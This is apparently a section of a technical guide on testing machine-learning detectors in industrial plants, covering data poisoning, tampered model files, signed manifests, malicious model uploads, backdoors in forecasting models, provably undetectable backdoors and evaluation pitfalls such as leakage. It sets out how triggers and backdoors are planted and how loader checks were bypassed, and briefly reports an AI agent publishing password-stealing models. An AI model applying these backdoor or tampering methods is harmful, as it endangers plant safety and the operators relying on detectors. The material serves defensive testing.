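Kravchik and colleagues also tested some defences. Lowering the detection threshold made poisoning harder, and on SWaT it could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer windows also made poisoning harder but reduced F1 by 2% to 4%. Running two detectors with different window lengths worked even better on artificial signals. For one attack size, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples against the first detector, five against the second and 62 against both together.

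### Checks before a retrained model goes live

These attacks are designed to leave the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged, so a retrained model that raises no false alarms may still be poisoned. The plant also needs to test the model on abnormal cases.

The simplest check is to limit how much the threshold and each sensor's stored average and standard deviation can change. The limit must apply to the total change since the last full approval as well as to each retraining. With only a weekly limit of 5%, the threshold could grow to more than 12 times its original value in a year. When the total change reaches its limit, someone should compare the sensors with independent measurements, such as a manual reading of the tank level. This can distinguish a real change in the plant from a series of false readings.

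The next check runs the old and new models on the same stored cases, including the overflow, a leak and a normal start-up. It should record whether an alarm sounds and how far each score is above the threshold. Suppose the overflow scores 1.60 times the threshold at approval, then 1.45, 1.30, 1.15 and 1.02 after four weekly retrainings. Every version still raises the alarm, but the version from the fifth retraining probably won't. The check should also include the originally approved model, because the decline is easy to overlook if each model is compared only with the previous week's.

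The stored cases must stay out of the training data, and the people or programs that retrain the model should not be able to change them. The cases also go out of date. For example, if the plant installs a larger pump, the level in the old overflow case rises too slowly, so engineers need to create a new case in the simulator and run the approved model on it before they retrain.

If a retrained model fails, the plant needs to restore an earlier one. A usable copy includes the weights, scaling values, threshold and code, because old weights with new scaling values make a different detector. Testers can practise this on the rig by restoring an old version and checking that it gives its original scores on the stored cases.

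Even the newest saved version of a model may have been trained on poisoned data. If an attacker has been adding poisoned data for five weeks, last week's model has already learned from four weeks of it. The plant should keep saved versions for longer than the slowest poisoning attack it wants to withstand would take, and record which data each version was trained on. After restoring a version from before the poisoning began, engineers must also remove the suspect readings from the training store, or the next retraining will poison the model again.

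## Testing for altered model files and settings

A model trained on clean data can still be altered later. Someone can change its files on the supplier's server, on the laptop used to carry them to the plant or on the computer that runs the model, and a careless update can do the same damage. Engineers test for this by changing one stored file or setting at a time on a test rig and recording whether anything detects the change.

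### A scaling value that silences an alarm

The invented water plant also has a small chemical tank that overflows at 1,000 millimetres. Its monitoring function divides each level reading by a stored maximum of 1,000 millimetres and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.85. At 900 millimetres the result is 900 / 1,000 = 0.90, so the alarm sounds. If someone changes the stored maximum to 1,200 millimetres, the same reading gives 900 / 1,200 = 0.75, and the alarm does not sound.

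With the altered value, the alarm sounds only when the level exceeds 0.85 × 1,200 = 1,020 millimetres. The tank overflows before that, so the alarm cannot sound in time. A check of the model's weights would not detect this change.

The table lists the artifacts that determine a function's output.

| Artifact | What an altered version could do | What should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make the model reproduce an overflow as if it were normal | Hash; known-answer test that includes an overflow |
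| Scaling values | Make a nearly full tank look ordinary | Hash; known-answer test that starts from raw readings |
| Thresholds | Silence alarms, or cause so many that operators ignore them | Comparison with the approved value; test cases on both sides of the threshold |
| Sensor-to-input mapping | Give the model another tank's level | Known-answer test with a different value on every sensor |
| Preprocessing code | Cap the level or repeat old readings | Hash; test cases with a rising level and a gap |
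| Runtime library (the software that runs the model) | Change the results or run an attacker's program | Hash; comparison with the component inventory |
| Update package | Replace everything above at once | Signature check before installation |

These artifacts are often stored in different places. The weights may be in a folder on a small computer beside the process, the threshold in a SCADA database and the mapping in a gateway that another company maintains. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to keep an inventory of their AI components and other components that rely on them. For testing, the inventory should also record where each artifact is, who can change it and which version the plant has approved.

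### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing 1,000 to 1,200 in the scaling file produces a different hash, so comparing the new hash with a stored one reveals the edit. This works only if the attacker can't also replace the stored hash.

A *digital signature* lets the plant detect an altered model file even if the attacker also replaces the file's hash. The supplier signs the original hash with a private key, and the plant checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker can calculate a new hash for the altered file but can't sign it without the private key. The plant still has to protect its copy of the public key, because an attacker who replaces it with their own can sign altered files that pass the check.

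Signing each file separately does not stop someone from mixing files from different model versions. If a technician combines the weights from June with the scaling values from March, both signatures are valid even though nobody approved the combination. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends a *signed manifest*, a list of all the model's files and their hashes with one signature over the whole list. The check passes only if every file the plant uses matches the list.

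A *component inventory*, or software bill of materials, lists the libraries and models inside a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the owner can look up which functions use it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to request this list from suppliers and ask where the suppliers host their models. But the list may be wrong. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif points out that the common inventory formats describe a model's origins without cryptographic proof. Sharif also notes that an encrypted connection protects a model only until the download ends.

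### The OpenSSF specification in 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signed manifests in June 2025. One signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets of any format or size (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so the supplier doesn't have to repackage the model. Signers can use their organisation's own certificates, a bare key or Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that ties a signature to an identity, so signers don't have to manage a long-term private key.

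The specification suits industrial functions because the software treats a model as a folder of files. A plant can put its scaling values, thresholds and mapping in the same folder and sign them together. But a signature on the folder does not protect the live threshold if the SCADA system keeps it in its own database.

Some companies, mostly large technology firms, have begun to adopt this signing method. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. IBM and Cohere have also adopted the method, according to the OpenSSF working group that developed it (AI/ML WG, 2026). Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package listing for the reference software's October 2025 release, gives the software's development status as "Alpha".

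In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the working group, said in an episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that version 1.2 would come soon. Version 2 is meant to gather every signed statement about a model into one file. Each file can currently hold only one, which is awkward for a plant that needs to record that model B is a compressed version of model A. Maruseac also described a future in which machine-learning frameworks would not load a model whose signature fails verification, but until then a plant has to run the check itself.

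### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them. If the supplier trained the model on contaminated data before signing it, the signature will still be valid. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

Tampering can also happen between training and signing. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training later resumed. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, so that changes made in between can be detected.

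A signature helps only if it comes from the right person. Several accounts on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, offer models under the name Llama, but only one belongs to Meta, the company that makes Llama. Some of the others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough to trust a model. A plant therefore needs a list of approved signers as well as a signature check.

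The owner needs a *provenance record*, a signed statement of the data and process that produced a model, to learn how the model was made. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) reports that SLSA, a framework for such records in ordinary software, reached "Graduated" status in early 2026. It also introduces a group working on provenance across a model's whole life. A provenance record is only the signer's claim, but it gives investigators a place to start if the model later malfunctions.

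### Files that run code when they load

Loading a model file can run code contained in it. Python's *pickle* format, long common for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Safer formats such as Safetensors store only numbers and a short description of them. A plant can refuse all pickle files, a policy CoSAI gives as an example.

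A safe format for the weights isn't enough if other model files can run code. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in a library for running models. An attacker could put a command in a model's configuration file, and the library would execute it when loading the model, even if the user had forbidden code from the model's publisher. The affected versions were downloaded an estimated 232 million times in six months. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

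A safety check can also fail because of when it runs. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported on three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image and video models, in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. According to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), the library fetched a model in two requests and applied its safety check only to the first. An attacker who changed the model's configuration between the requests could run unchecked code. Few plants use image generators, but any loader that checks one copy of a file and then opens another has the same weakness.

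Attackers have also uploaded harmful models. In November 2026, an AI agent published models on Hugging Face whose configuration files pointed to a program that steals passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an account of research by the security company JFrog, reports that the site gave no warning about one of the models, which contained no weights for a scan to examine.

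*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign affected GGUF, a file format for running language models locally, which a plant might use for an operator's assistant. The attacker hid a remote-control program after the end of the model's data, and later changed the template that formats each conversation so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. A plant that accepted only files matching the hash it had originally approved would have rejected the changed version, but its approved copy might already have contained the hidden program.

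### Replacing artifacts on a test rig

Testers start with an approved package that loads correctly, make one change and try to load it again. They restore the package before the next change.

| Change | Correct result | Mistake the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one digit in the scaling file | Refusal | The signature covers only the weights |
| Add a code file to the folder | Refusal | The software ignores files that are not in the manifest |
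| Delete the signature | Refusal | The software treats a missing signature as nothing to check |
| Sign the package with an unapproved key | Refusal | The software accepts any valid signature |
| Combine files from two approved versions | Refusal | Each file has its own signature |
| Swap a file after the check but before loading | Refusal, or the checked copy loads | The software checks one copy and loads another |
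| Edit the threshold while the function is running | Warning to an engineer | The check runs only at start-up |

The second-to-last row follows CoSAI's advice to verify a model immediately before loading it. The last row matters because an industrial function may run for months without a restart. Engineers can repeat the hash check every hour and compare the values in use with the approved ones.

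The testers also need to check what happens after a refusal. If the function stops, an attacker can switch it off by damaging one file. It should instead load the last approved version from protected storage, or switch to the fallback if that fails. Either way, a person has to receive the warning.

### Known-answer tests

A *known-answer test* runs fixed inputs through the installed function and compares the outputs with stored correct ones. Unlike a signature check, it can expose a wrong setting in a gateway or database outside the signed folder. Engineers should always run the test after installing the model, converting it to another file format or compressing it.

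Testers should enter inputs as raw readings, as early in the path as possible. Sending 900 millimetres through the chemical tank's whole function gives 0.75 instead of 0.90, so the test fails and reveals the altered maximum. If a tester instead gives the alarm logic the scaled value 0.90 directly, the alarm sounds and the alteration goes unnoticed.

A test case that sets all 40 of the main detector's readings to their averages is nearly useless. Each scaled reading is then zero, whether the stored standard deviation of the tank level is the correct 0.20 metres or a falsified 2.0. A good set of cases shifts every sensor's reading away from its average by a different amount, which also exposes swapped inputs. For a detector that examines 60 seconds at a time, each case must be a full sequence that starts from the same state.

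Converted and compressed models rarely give exactly the same outputs as the original, so the test needs a tolerance. Suppose a compressed version of the chemical tank's function stores values between 0 and 1 in 256 steps. Rounding then causes an error of up to 0.002, and the engineers set the tolerance at 0.005.

| Stored maximum | Result at 900 mm | Difference from 0.90 | Level needed for an alarm | Test result |
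|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mm (correct) | 0.900 | 0 | 850 mm | Pass |
| 1,005 mm | 0.8955 | 0.0045 | 854 mm | Pass |
| 1,020 mm | 0.882 | 0.018 | 867 mm | Fail |
| 1,200 mm | 0.750 | 0.150 | 1,020 mm | Fail |

The tolerance allows a small change, but with that change the liquid rises only 4 millimetres further before the alarm sounds. Engineers can calculate the tolerance from the largest acceptable delay. If compressing the model is enough to exceed the tolerance, they need to compress it less. Reinstalling identical files on identical hardware should reproduce the outputs almost exactly, so that test can use a much tighter tolerance.

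Rounding can also change an alarm decision when a value is very close to the threshold. The test should therefore include values slightly further away, such as 840 and 860 millimetres, and require the correct alarm decision for both. It should also cover rare states such as a start-up or a leak, because compression can make the model respond worse to them while hardly changing its average accuracy.

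Language-model assistants complicate this test because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, their developers usually build in some randomness. Engineers can turn the randomness off for the test if the software allows it. Otherwise, they can ask each question several times and check that every answer contains the required facts.

The stored answers need the same protection as the stored cases for retrained models, because someone who changes the maximum to 1,200 millimetres could also change the stored answer to 0.75.

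### Old versions and the update path

The signature on an old model file remains valid, so an attacker who cannot forge a signature may install an old version to bring back a flaw that the supplier has since fixed. To test for this, the engineers install version 5 on the rig and then try to install a correctly signed version 3. The rig should reject version 3 unless an authorised person approves it.

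The engineers then give that approval, because the plant may need version 3 in an emergency. As with a retrained model, they check that the whole version is restored and gives its original results. The record of the lowest permitted version must be stored outside the update package, or an old package could lower that limit.

Removable media need particular attention because many plants have no direct connection to the supplier. In the 2026 SANS survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15% a year earlier. The share naming the supply chain rose from 21% to 30%. Help Net Security reports that, over the same period, protection for removable media and portable devices fell from fourth to seventh in budget priority.

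An update for the invented plant might go from the supplier's website to a virus-scanning station, then by USB stick to an engineering laptop and finally to the computer that runs the detector. The tester alters one harmless file at each step in turn. If only the scanning station checks the signature, a change made on the laptop gets through. The computer that runs the detector should therefore do the final check.

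Isolated plants can still use signatures, since the OpenSSF format supports private certificates and private Sigstore services. But notice that a supplier has withdrawn a stolen key may not reach them. The tester can sign a package with a withdrawn test key and measure how long the plant continues to accept the package.

If an engineer converts a model, for example by compressing it, the supplier's signature no longer matches the new file. CoSAI advises whoever transforms a model to sign the new version. The plant should also keep the original model and the known-answer test results for both versions, because those results are the best evidence that the two behave alike.

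### Backdoors in forecasting models

A model with a backdoor can pass all the checks described so far. If the supplier signs the model after the backdoor is inserted, the signature is valid and the hashes match. The model's outputs also match the stored answers, because none of the test inputs contains the trigger.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *BACKTIME* how to put a backdoor into models that forecast many quantities at once. The attacker picks points in the training data where an ordinary model predicts badly, because the attack works best there. At each point, the attacker overwrites four time steps with a trigger (a small fluctuation in selected variables) and the next seven with the pattern the attacker wants the model to forecast. A model trained on this data learns that the pattern follows the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to live readings.

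The researchers poisoned 3% of the moments and 30% of the variables. The table gives the average error of three models on road-traffic data.

| Training data | Error on normal inputs | Distance from the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.27 | 35.62 |
| Poisoned | 18.23 | 17.52 |

When the trigger was present, the poisoned models followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they followed real traffic when it was absent. They were only slightly less accurate on normal inputs. Two anomaly detectors that searched the training data for the altered stretches did little better than chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.65. But each poisoned moment overwrites eleven time steps, so the attacker changes more of the data than the 3% figure suggests.

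Later work extended the threat from the 12-step forecasts in *BACKTIME* to forecasts of up to 720 steps in *BadTime* (2025). The attacker in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) can choose where in the forecast the false pattern appears, and needs the training data but no knowledge of the model. *Mind the Intention* (2026) is closer to industrial use because its attack is designed to disrupt a power distribution network whose operators rely on the forecasts.

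Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a fault detector on a simulated power grid to classify real faults as normal when a trigger was present. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 without the backdoor. A buyer would probably not notice the difference without a clean version for comparison. The attacker took part in the training, so the result applies more to a dishonest supplier than to an outsider who can only alter records.

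Most existing defences transfer poorly to forecasting. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 of them from image and text classification. Three try to detect triggered inputs at run time, and their AUCs against the *BACKTIME* attack were between 0.39 and 0.55. Defences that filter out whole training samples also did little, perhaps because a backdoor affects only some variables and the clean variables hide it.

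The next table gives results on the traffic data for three defences that helped. A larger distance from the attacker's pattern is better.

| Defence | Needs trusted clean data | Error on normal inputs | Distance from the attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-pruning (removes little-used parts of the network, then retrains it) | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB (acts during training) | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
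| TimeGuard (trains on the most trustworthy variables first) | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

TimeGuard is a clear improvement, but it works only during training, so a plant that buys a finished model can't use it. The plant can instead scan the model or retrain it on trusted data. Before relying on a scanner, testers should train a backdoor into a copy of the detector and check whether the scanner finds it. If the scanner misses it, a clean result for the supplier's model is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

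### Backdoors that efficient testing cannot find

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This includes every test anyone could practically run on a large model.

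The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden part to the model that checks whether some of the input's least significant digits form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Someone with the private key can alter any input slightly to include a signature. If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only run the model can't find an input on which it differs from the original. Even a tester who sees some inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one.

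This result assumes that the tester doesn't look inside the model, where the signature check might be visible. The second construction removes that assumption for two simple kinds of model. Training either kind starts with random numbers, which the dishonest trainer replaces with numbers that only look random. The trainer then follows the normal procedure on the real training data. Even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

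The proof for the first kind of model, random Fourier features, assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This is the problem of telling truly random data from data with a hidden periodic pattern, and its difficulty rests on that of well-studied lattice problems. The proof for the second kind, a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assumes that a particular kind of sparse pattern is hard to detect in random data. An efficient solution to either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

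The second construction has not been extended to the deep autoencoders and recurrent networks that many industrial detectors use. But the first works for any classifier, including one that labels readings as normal or abnormal, and testers often can't inspect the model inside a commercial product. A known-answer test or a search for harmful inputs can therefore find some backdoors but can't rule them out. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which tries to remove backdoors from a neural network for intrusion detection, also acknowledges this theoretical limit.

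The attacker still has to get the trigger into the plant's data. A common type of digital signature has 512 bits. In the invented plant, an attacker who controls the tank's PLC can change nine readings a second, or 540 in a 60-second window. One bit per reading, such as whether the last digit is odd or even, would be enough to carry the signature.

Rounding could remove such a trigger. If the level gauge is accurate to 5 millimetres but reports hundredths of a millimetre, the extra digits add little useful information but give an attacker somewhere to hide a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a related defence that adds random noise to the input. It works if the defender knows how large the trigger's changes can be, but a trainer who expects the defence can design a larger trigger. The signature-based backdoor can also survive retraining.

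### What to do when tests cannot rule out a backdoor

The owner can control more of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly. The owner would also have to supply the random numbers, or have other proof that they were random, because the second construction tampers only with those numbers. Proving that the training was done correctly takes much more computing than the training itself, and it suits only a supplier who provides computing power, not one who designs the model.

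Many plants could take the simpler option of training a small detector themselves, because a laptop can train a small autoencoder in minutes. They would use their own records, code they have reviewed and random numbers they have chosen. They would no longer have to trust the supplier's training, but they would still have to trust their data and software libraries.

Testers can assume that a model trained by somebody else contains a backdoor and measure how much harm the backdoor could do. They replace the model on the rig with a small program that behaves normally until the tester sends a signal, then gives the worst possible output. A program that replaces the main tank's anomaly detector reports no anomaly while the tank fills. If the program replaces the pump-scheduling function, it writes the highest stop level it can and raises the level again after every correction.

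The plant passes if other protections, such as the volume check and the limit in the PLC, keep the water below 2.60 metres. The test should also assume that whoever triggers the backdoor can falsify the tank's nine readings, which can defeat the volume check. In that case, the plant needs a protection the attacker can't reach, such as a separately wired high-level switch. The tester raises the simulated water level to the switch and confirms that the pump stops. In the invented plant, the switch is at 2.80 metres, so the engineers would have to lower it to meet the 2.60-metre limit.

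## Checking that a test score measures what it seems to

A detector can score well on a test without being good at detecting attacks. Suppose engineers record the invented water plant's normal operation in March and stage their attacks in July, when the water is warmer and the SCADA server runs newer software. A model that has only learned to tell July from March would get a perfect score by flagging everything recorded in July and nothing recorded in March. In use, it would raise alarms all summer, even when the plant was running normally.

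### Telling the recordings apart before any attack

ProvICS, the dataset from a simulated chemical reactor, has normal operation in one recording and all four attack campaigns in another. In a study published in October 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured how much the difference between the two recordings contributes to a detector's score.

They tested four data sources separately: program activity on the supervisory computer, program activity on the controller, network messages and 22 process readings. For each source, they trained an isolation forest (IForest in the SWaT comparison above) on the first 70% of the normal recording. They repeated this with windows of 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

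Their first check uses only the part of the attack recording before the first labelled attack. The detector should score windows from this part much like windows from the unused 30% of the normal recording, giving an AUC near 0.5. Instead, the AUC was between 0.944 and 0.998 for the computer, controller and network data, and between 0.763 and 0.786 for the process readings. A separate classifier, trained to name the recording a window came from, reached an AUC of 1.000 on each of the first three sources. The researchers had already removed timestamps, addresses and other obvious giveaways.

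The cause is still unknown. The researchers tried to pair windows with similar process readings from the two recordings, but at least 7 of the 22 variables still differed too much. The reactor may therefore have been running under different conditions in the two recordings.

Other datasets contain simpler giveaways. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a model whose inputs included calendar timestamps caught 99.86% of attack traffic, because the date alone largely separated attacks from normal traffic. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026), which describes a data-format artifact in the Edge-IIoTset dataset, suggests a quick check using a model that is too crude for the task, such as naive Bayes. If that model gets a perfect score, the inputs probably give away the answer.

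### Comparing attacks with background from the same recording

The second check in Ozbek and colleagues' study keeps the detector, its scores and the attack windows the same, and changes only the normal windows used for comparison. The usual comparison takes these from the normal recording. The *same-recording comparison* takes them from the attack recording, at least five minutes away from any labelled attack. The effect of the change is

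$$\text{gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{separate recording}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{same recording}}$$

| Data source | Gap with 5-second windows | Gap with 60-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory computer | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Controller | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Network messages | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Process readings | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| First three combined | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| All four combined | About 0.23 | About 0.23 |

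AUC can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.54 means the same-recording AUC was at most 0.46, which is worse than chance. Combining the first three sources made the problem worse at three of the four window lengths, probably because all three carried the same differences between the recordings.

The ranking of the data sources also reversed. Network messages were the best single source in the usual comparison, and process readings were the best in the same-recording comparison, at every window length. An owner who relied on the usual comparison might have paid for network monitoring when the process readings were more useful. The reversal may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from one test rig, some of the attacks targeted the process directly, and the released network data lack the values written to the controller.

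Differences between the recordings don't explain the whole gap. If an attack's effects outlast its label, some windows labelled normal are abnormal, which lowers the same-recording AUC. Widening the excluded period from 5 to 15 minutes hardly changed the gap, but effects lasting longer than that are plausible, at least in the campaign that altered the control logic.

The check worked as intended on artificial data, where the researchers knew the answer. When they made the recordings differ more from one another but kept the evidence of attacks constant, the usual AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.983, while the same-recording AUC stayed at 0.76.

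The effect was much smaller on HAI, the dataset from three linked laboratory rigs. Ozbek and colleagues paired four of its attack files with three normal files. The table gives the gap for each pair.

| Attack file | Normal file 1 | Normal file 2 | Normal file 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | −0.064 | −0.032 | +0.034 |
| Test 3 | +0.022 | +0.066 | +0.012 |
| Test 4 | +0.019 | −0.027 | +0.026 |
| Test 5 | +0.042 | +0.030 | +0.035 |

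For two of the attack files, whether the gap is positive or negative depends on which normal file is used. Separate recordings therefore don't always inflate a score, and testers have to measure the gap on their own data.

### Shuffling the attack schedule

A detector's score may be high for a whole attack campaign without rising during the attacks themselves. To check for this, Ozbek and colleagues compared the real attack schedule with random ones:

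1. Average the detector's scores over the labelled attack periods.
2. Draw up a false schedule with the same number of attacks, of the same lengths, at random times in the same recording. The false attacks must not overlap one another or fall close to the real ones.
3. Average the same scores over the false periods.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a false schedule gives an average at least as high as the real one.

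With 2,000 false schedules and 60-second windows, no false schedule scored as well as the real one for the detector using process readings or the one using all four sources combined. About 13% of the false schedules scored at least as well as the real one for the detector using network messages, and about 19% did for the one using the first three sources combined. The scores of these last two detectors were only weakly related to the times of the attacks.

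A detector can pass this check without finding individual attacks. If its score is high throughout a busy hour that contains six attacks, the real attack schedule will still match its scores better than most random schedules do. The researchers confirmed this with artificial scores.

### How one long alarm collects credit

To count the attacks a detector caught, testers merge consecutive flagged windows into one alarm, then match alarms to attacks. Under the most generous matching rule, an attack is caught if any alarm overlaps it. By this rule, the detector that combined all four ProvICS sources caught 96.3% of attacks with 60-second windows. When Ozbek and colleagues allowed each alarm to match only one attack, the figure fell to 12.3%.

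The detector raised an average of only 1.3 alarms per test run, but it was in alarm for 93% to 95% of the time outside the labelled attacks. The longest alarm lasted 3.8 hours.

Suppose an eight-hour test on the invented plant contains five ten-minute attacks, starting at minutes 60, 140, 220, 300 and 380. Detector A raises one alarm, from minute 50 to minute 470. Detector B raises a ten-minute alarm two minutes into each of the first four attacks and misses the fifth.

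| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught if any overlap counts | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Attacks caught if each alarm can match only one | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Attack minutes flagged | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Other minutes in alarm | 370 of 430 (86%) | 8 of 430 (2%) |

Detector A scores best on the first and third measures, although it is almost useless. Its alarm was already sounding when the first attack began, so it gave the operators no new signal of any attack.

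The one-to-one rule can be too strict. If an attacker carries out six steps in an hour, one alarm that starts at the first step and lasts the hour may be what operators need. Ozbek and colleagues offer the rule as a way to expose long alarms, and don't recommend it as the definition of detection in every plant. Alarm time outside the labelled attack periods isn't necessarily false either, because the process may still be recovering from an attack. A report should therefore give the event count, the time in alarm and the delay before the first alarm.

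Another generous rule, *point adjustment*, was the standard in research for years. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. Suppose a program flags each second at random with a probability of 0.1%, on a day with one 80-minute overflow. It has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the overflow's 4,800 seconds, in which case the rule counts all of them as detected. It also flags about 82 normal seconds. Its precision is then 4,800 / 4,882, or 98%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 score is 0.99.

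Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could still score well on several proposed replacements for point adjustment. None of the replacements was easy to fool with a single random run, but some were easy to fool with the best of several runs. On a measure called affiliation-F1, the best of three random runs came within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the data series. Measures based on the ROC curve, such as AUC, took about 9 to 11 runs to fool to the same degree. Measures based on precision and recall across all thresholds were much harder to fool. A test report should therefore state the number of runs and give the results of all of them.

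### Turning an alarm rate into a workload

A false-positive rate means little without the number of decisions the detector makes in a day. Blakely fixed the rate before seeing any results and calculated how many false alarms it would produce each day. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29.

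Two detectors with the same rate on the same data can also create different workloads. In Blakely's comparison, one neural network produced only about one score for every 20 produced by the detectors that scored each sample, so it could raise far fewer alarms at the same rate. Operators can more easily judge alarms per week and the share of time in alarm.

AUC does not measure how much work false alarms create. Suppose every attack window scores higher than 95% of normal windows but lower than the other 5%. The AUC is 0.95, which looks excellent, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags at least 5% of normal time, or 72 minutes a day, and a stricter threshold catches no attacks. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, uses the detection rate at a fixed 1% false-positive rate as its main measure.

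### Setting the threshold before the test

Testers who choose a threshold after seeing the test scores can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose three simulated overflows score 1.60, 1.30 and 1.10, and the highest normal score in the test is 1.05. A threshold of 1.07 catches all three overflows with no false alarms. But if the highest score in last month's normal data was 1.20, a threshold set beforehand would have been at least that high, and the detector would have missed the third overflow.

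Testers should set the threshold using normal data that was used neither to train nor to test the model. A model usually reproduces its training data more accurately than new data, so a threshold based on training scores is often too low and produces more false alarms in use than planned. Blakely acknowledges setting thresholds on training data and not measuring the effect.

A threshold fixed in advance may still not produce the intended alarm rate. Ozbek and colleagues set theirs so that 1.4% of the calibration windows would raise an alarm, using the same data for calibration and training. In the attack recording, the detector that combined all four sources was in alarm for more than 90% of the time outside attacks. The researchers then recalculated the threshold from random resamples of the calibration data, without changing the model or its test scores. The detector that combined the three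 computer, controller and network sources was in alarm for between 13% and 94% of the time outside attacks, depending on the resample.

Some detectors adjust their own thresholds to keep the alarm rate steady. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) warns that the thresholds also adjust to a slow fault, so the alarm rate stays on target while the fault goes undetected. Testers should test any such detector with a slow drift and record the true size of the drift at the first alarm.

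Results at a single threshold also don't show how the number of missed attacks changes with the number of false alarms. With thresholds set to give one false alarm a week, detector X might catch 70% of overflows and detector Y 60%. At one a month, X might catch 30% and Y 55%. A plant that can tolerate only one false alarm a month should buy Y, but a buyer who saw only the weekly results would choose X. Testers should therefore choose several false-alarm rates in advance and report the results at all of them.

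### Leakage from random splits

*Data leakage* gives a model information during training that it would not have in use. In plant data, the usual cause is splitting individual records at random between the training and test sets. The invented tank's level rises by at most 0.17 millimetres a second, so a test record is almost identical to its neighbours in the training data. Overlapping windows make the leakage worse, because two 60-second windows that start a second apart share 59 of their 60 readings.

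Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect on models that diagnose faulty bearings from vibration. Earlier comparisons changed both the training and test data, so a lower score might have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test set. The table gives the average AUC on data from Paderborn University for three ways of presenting the vibration signal to the model.

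| What the test data share with the training data | Raw signal | Frequencies | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: different bearings | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Same bearings, different operating conditions | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Same bearings, repeat of the same run | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same recordings, later part | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models had largely learned to recognise individual bearings. Leakage also hid the most useful result, which was that the envelope spectrum was clearly the best input for new bearings. In the last two rows, it looked no better than the other inputs. The researchers also checked how 18 papers from 2025 had split their bearing data. Eight used random splits, nine split by operating conditions, and one did not specify its method. All 18 reported scores above 94%.

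Leakage can inflate one score and leave another almost unchanged. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, one model's recall was 79.65% when each capture file was kept entirely in training or testing, and 93.65% when the data was split at random. Its F1 score barely changed, so a reader who looked only at F1 would have missed the leakage.

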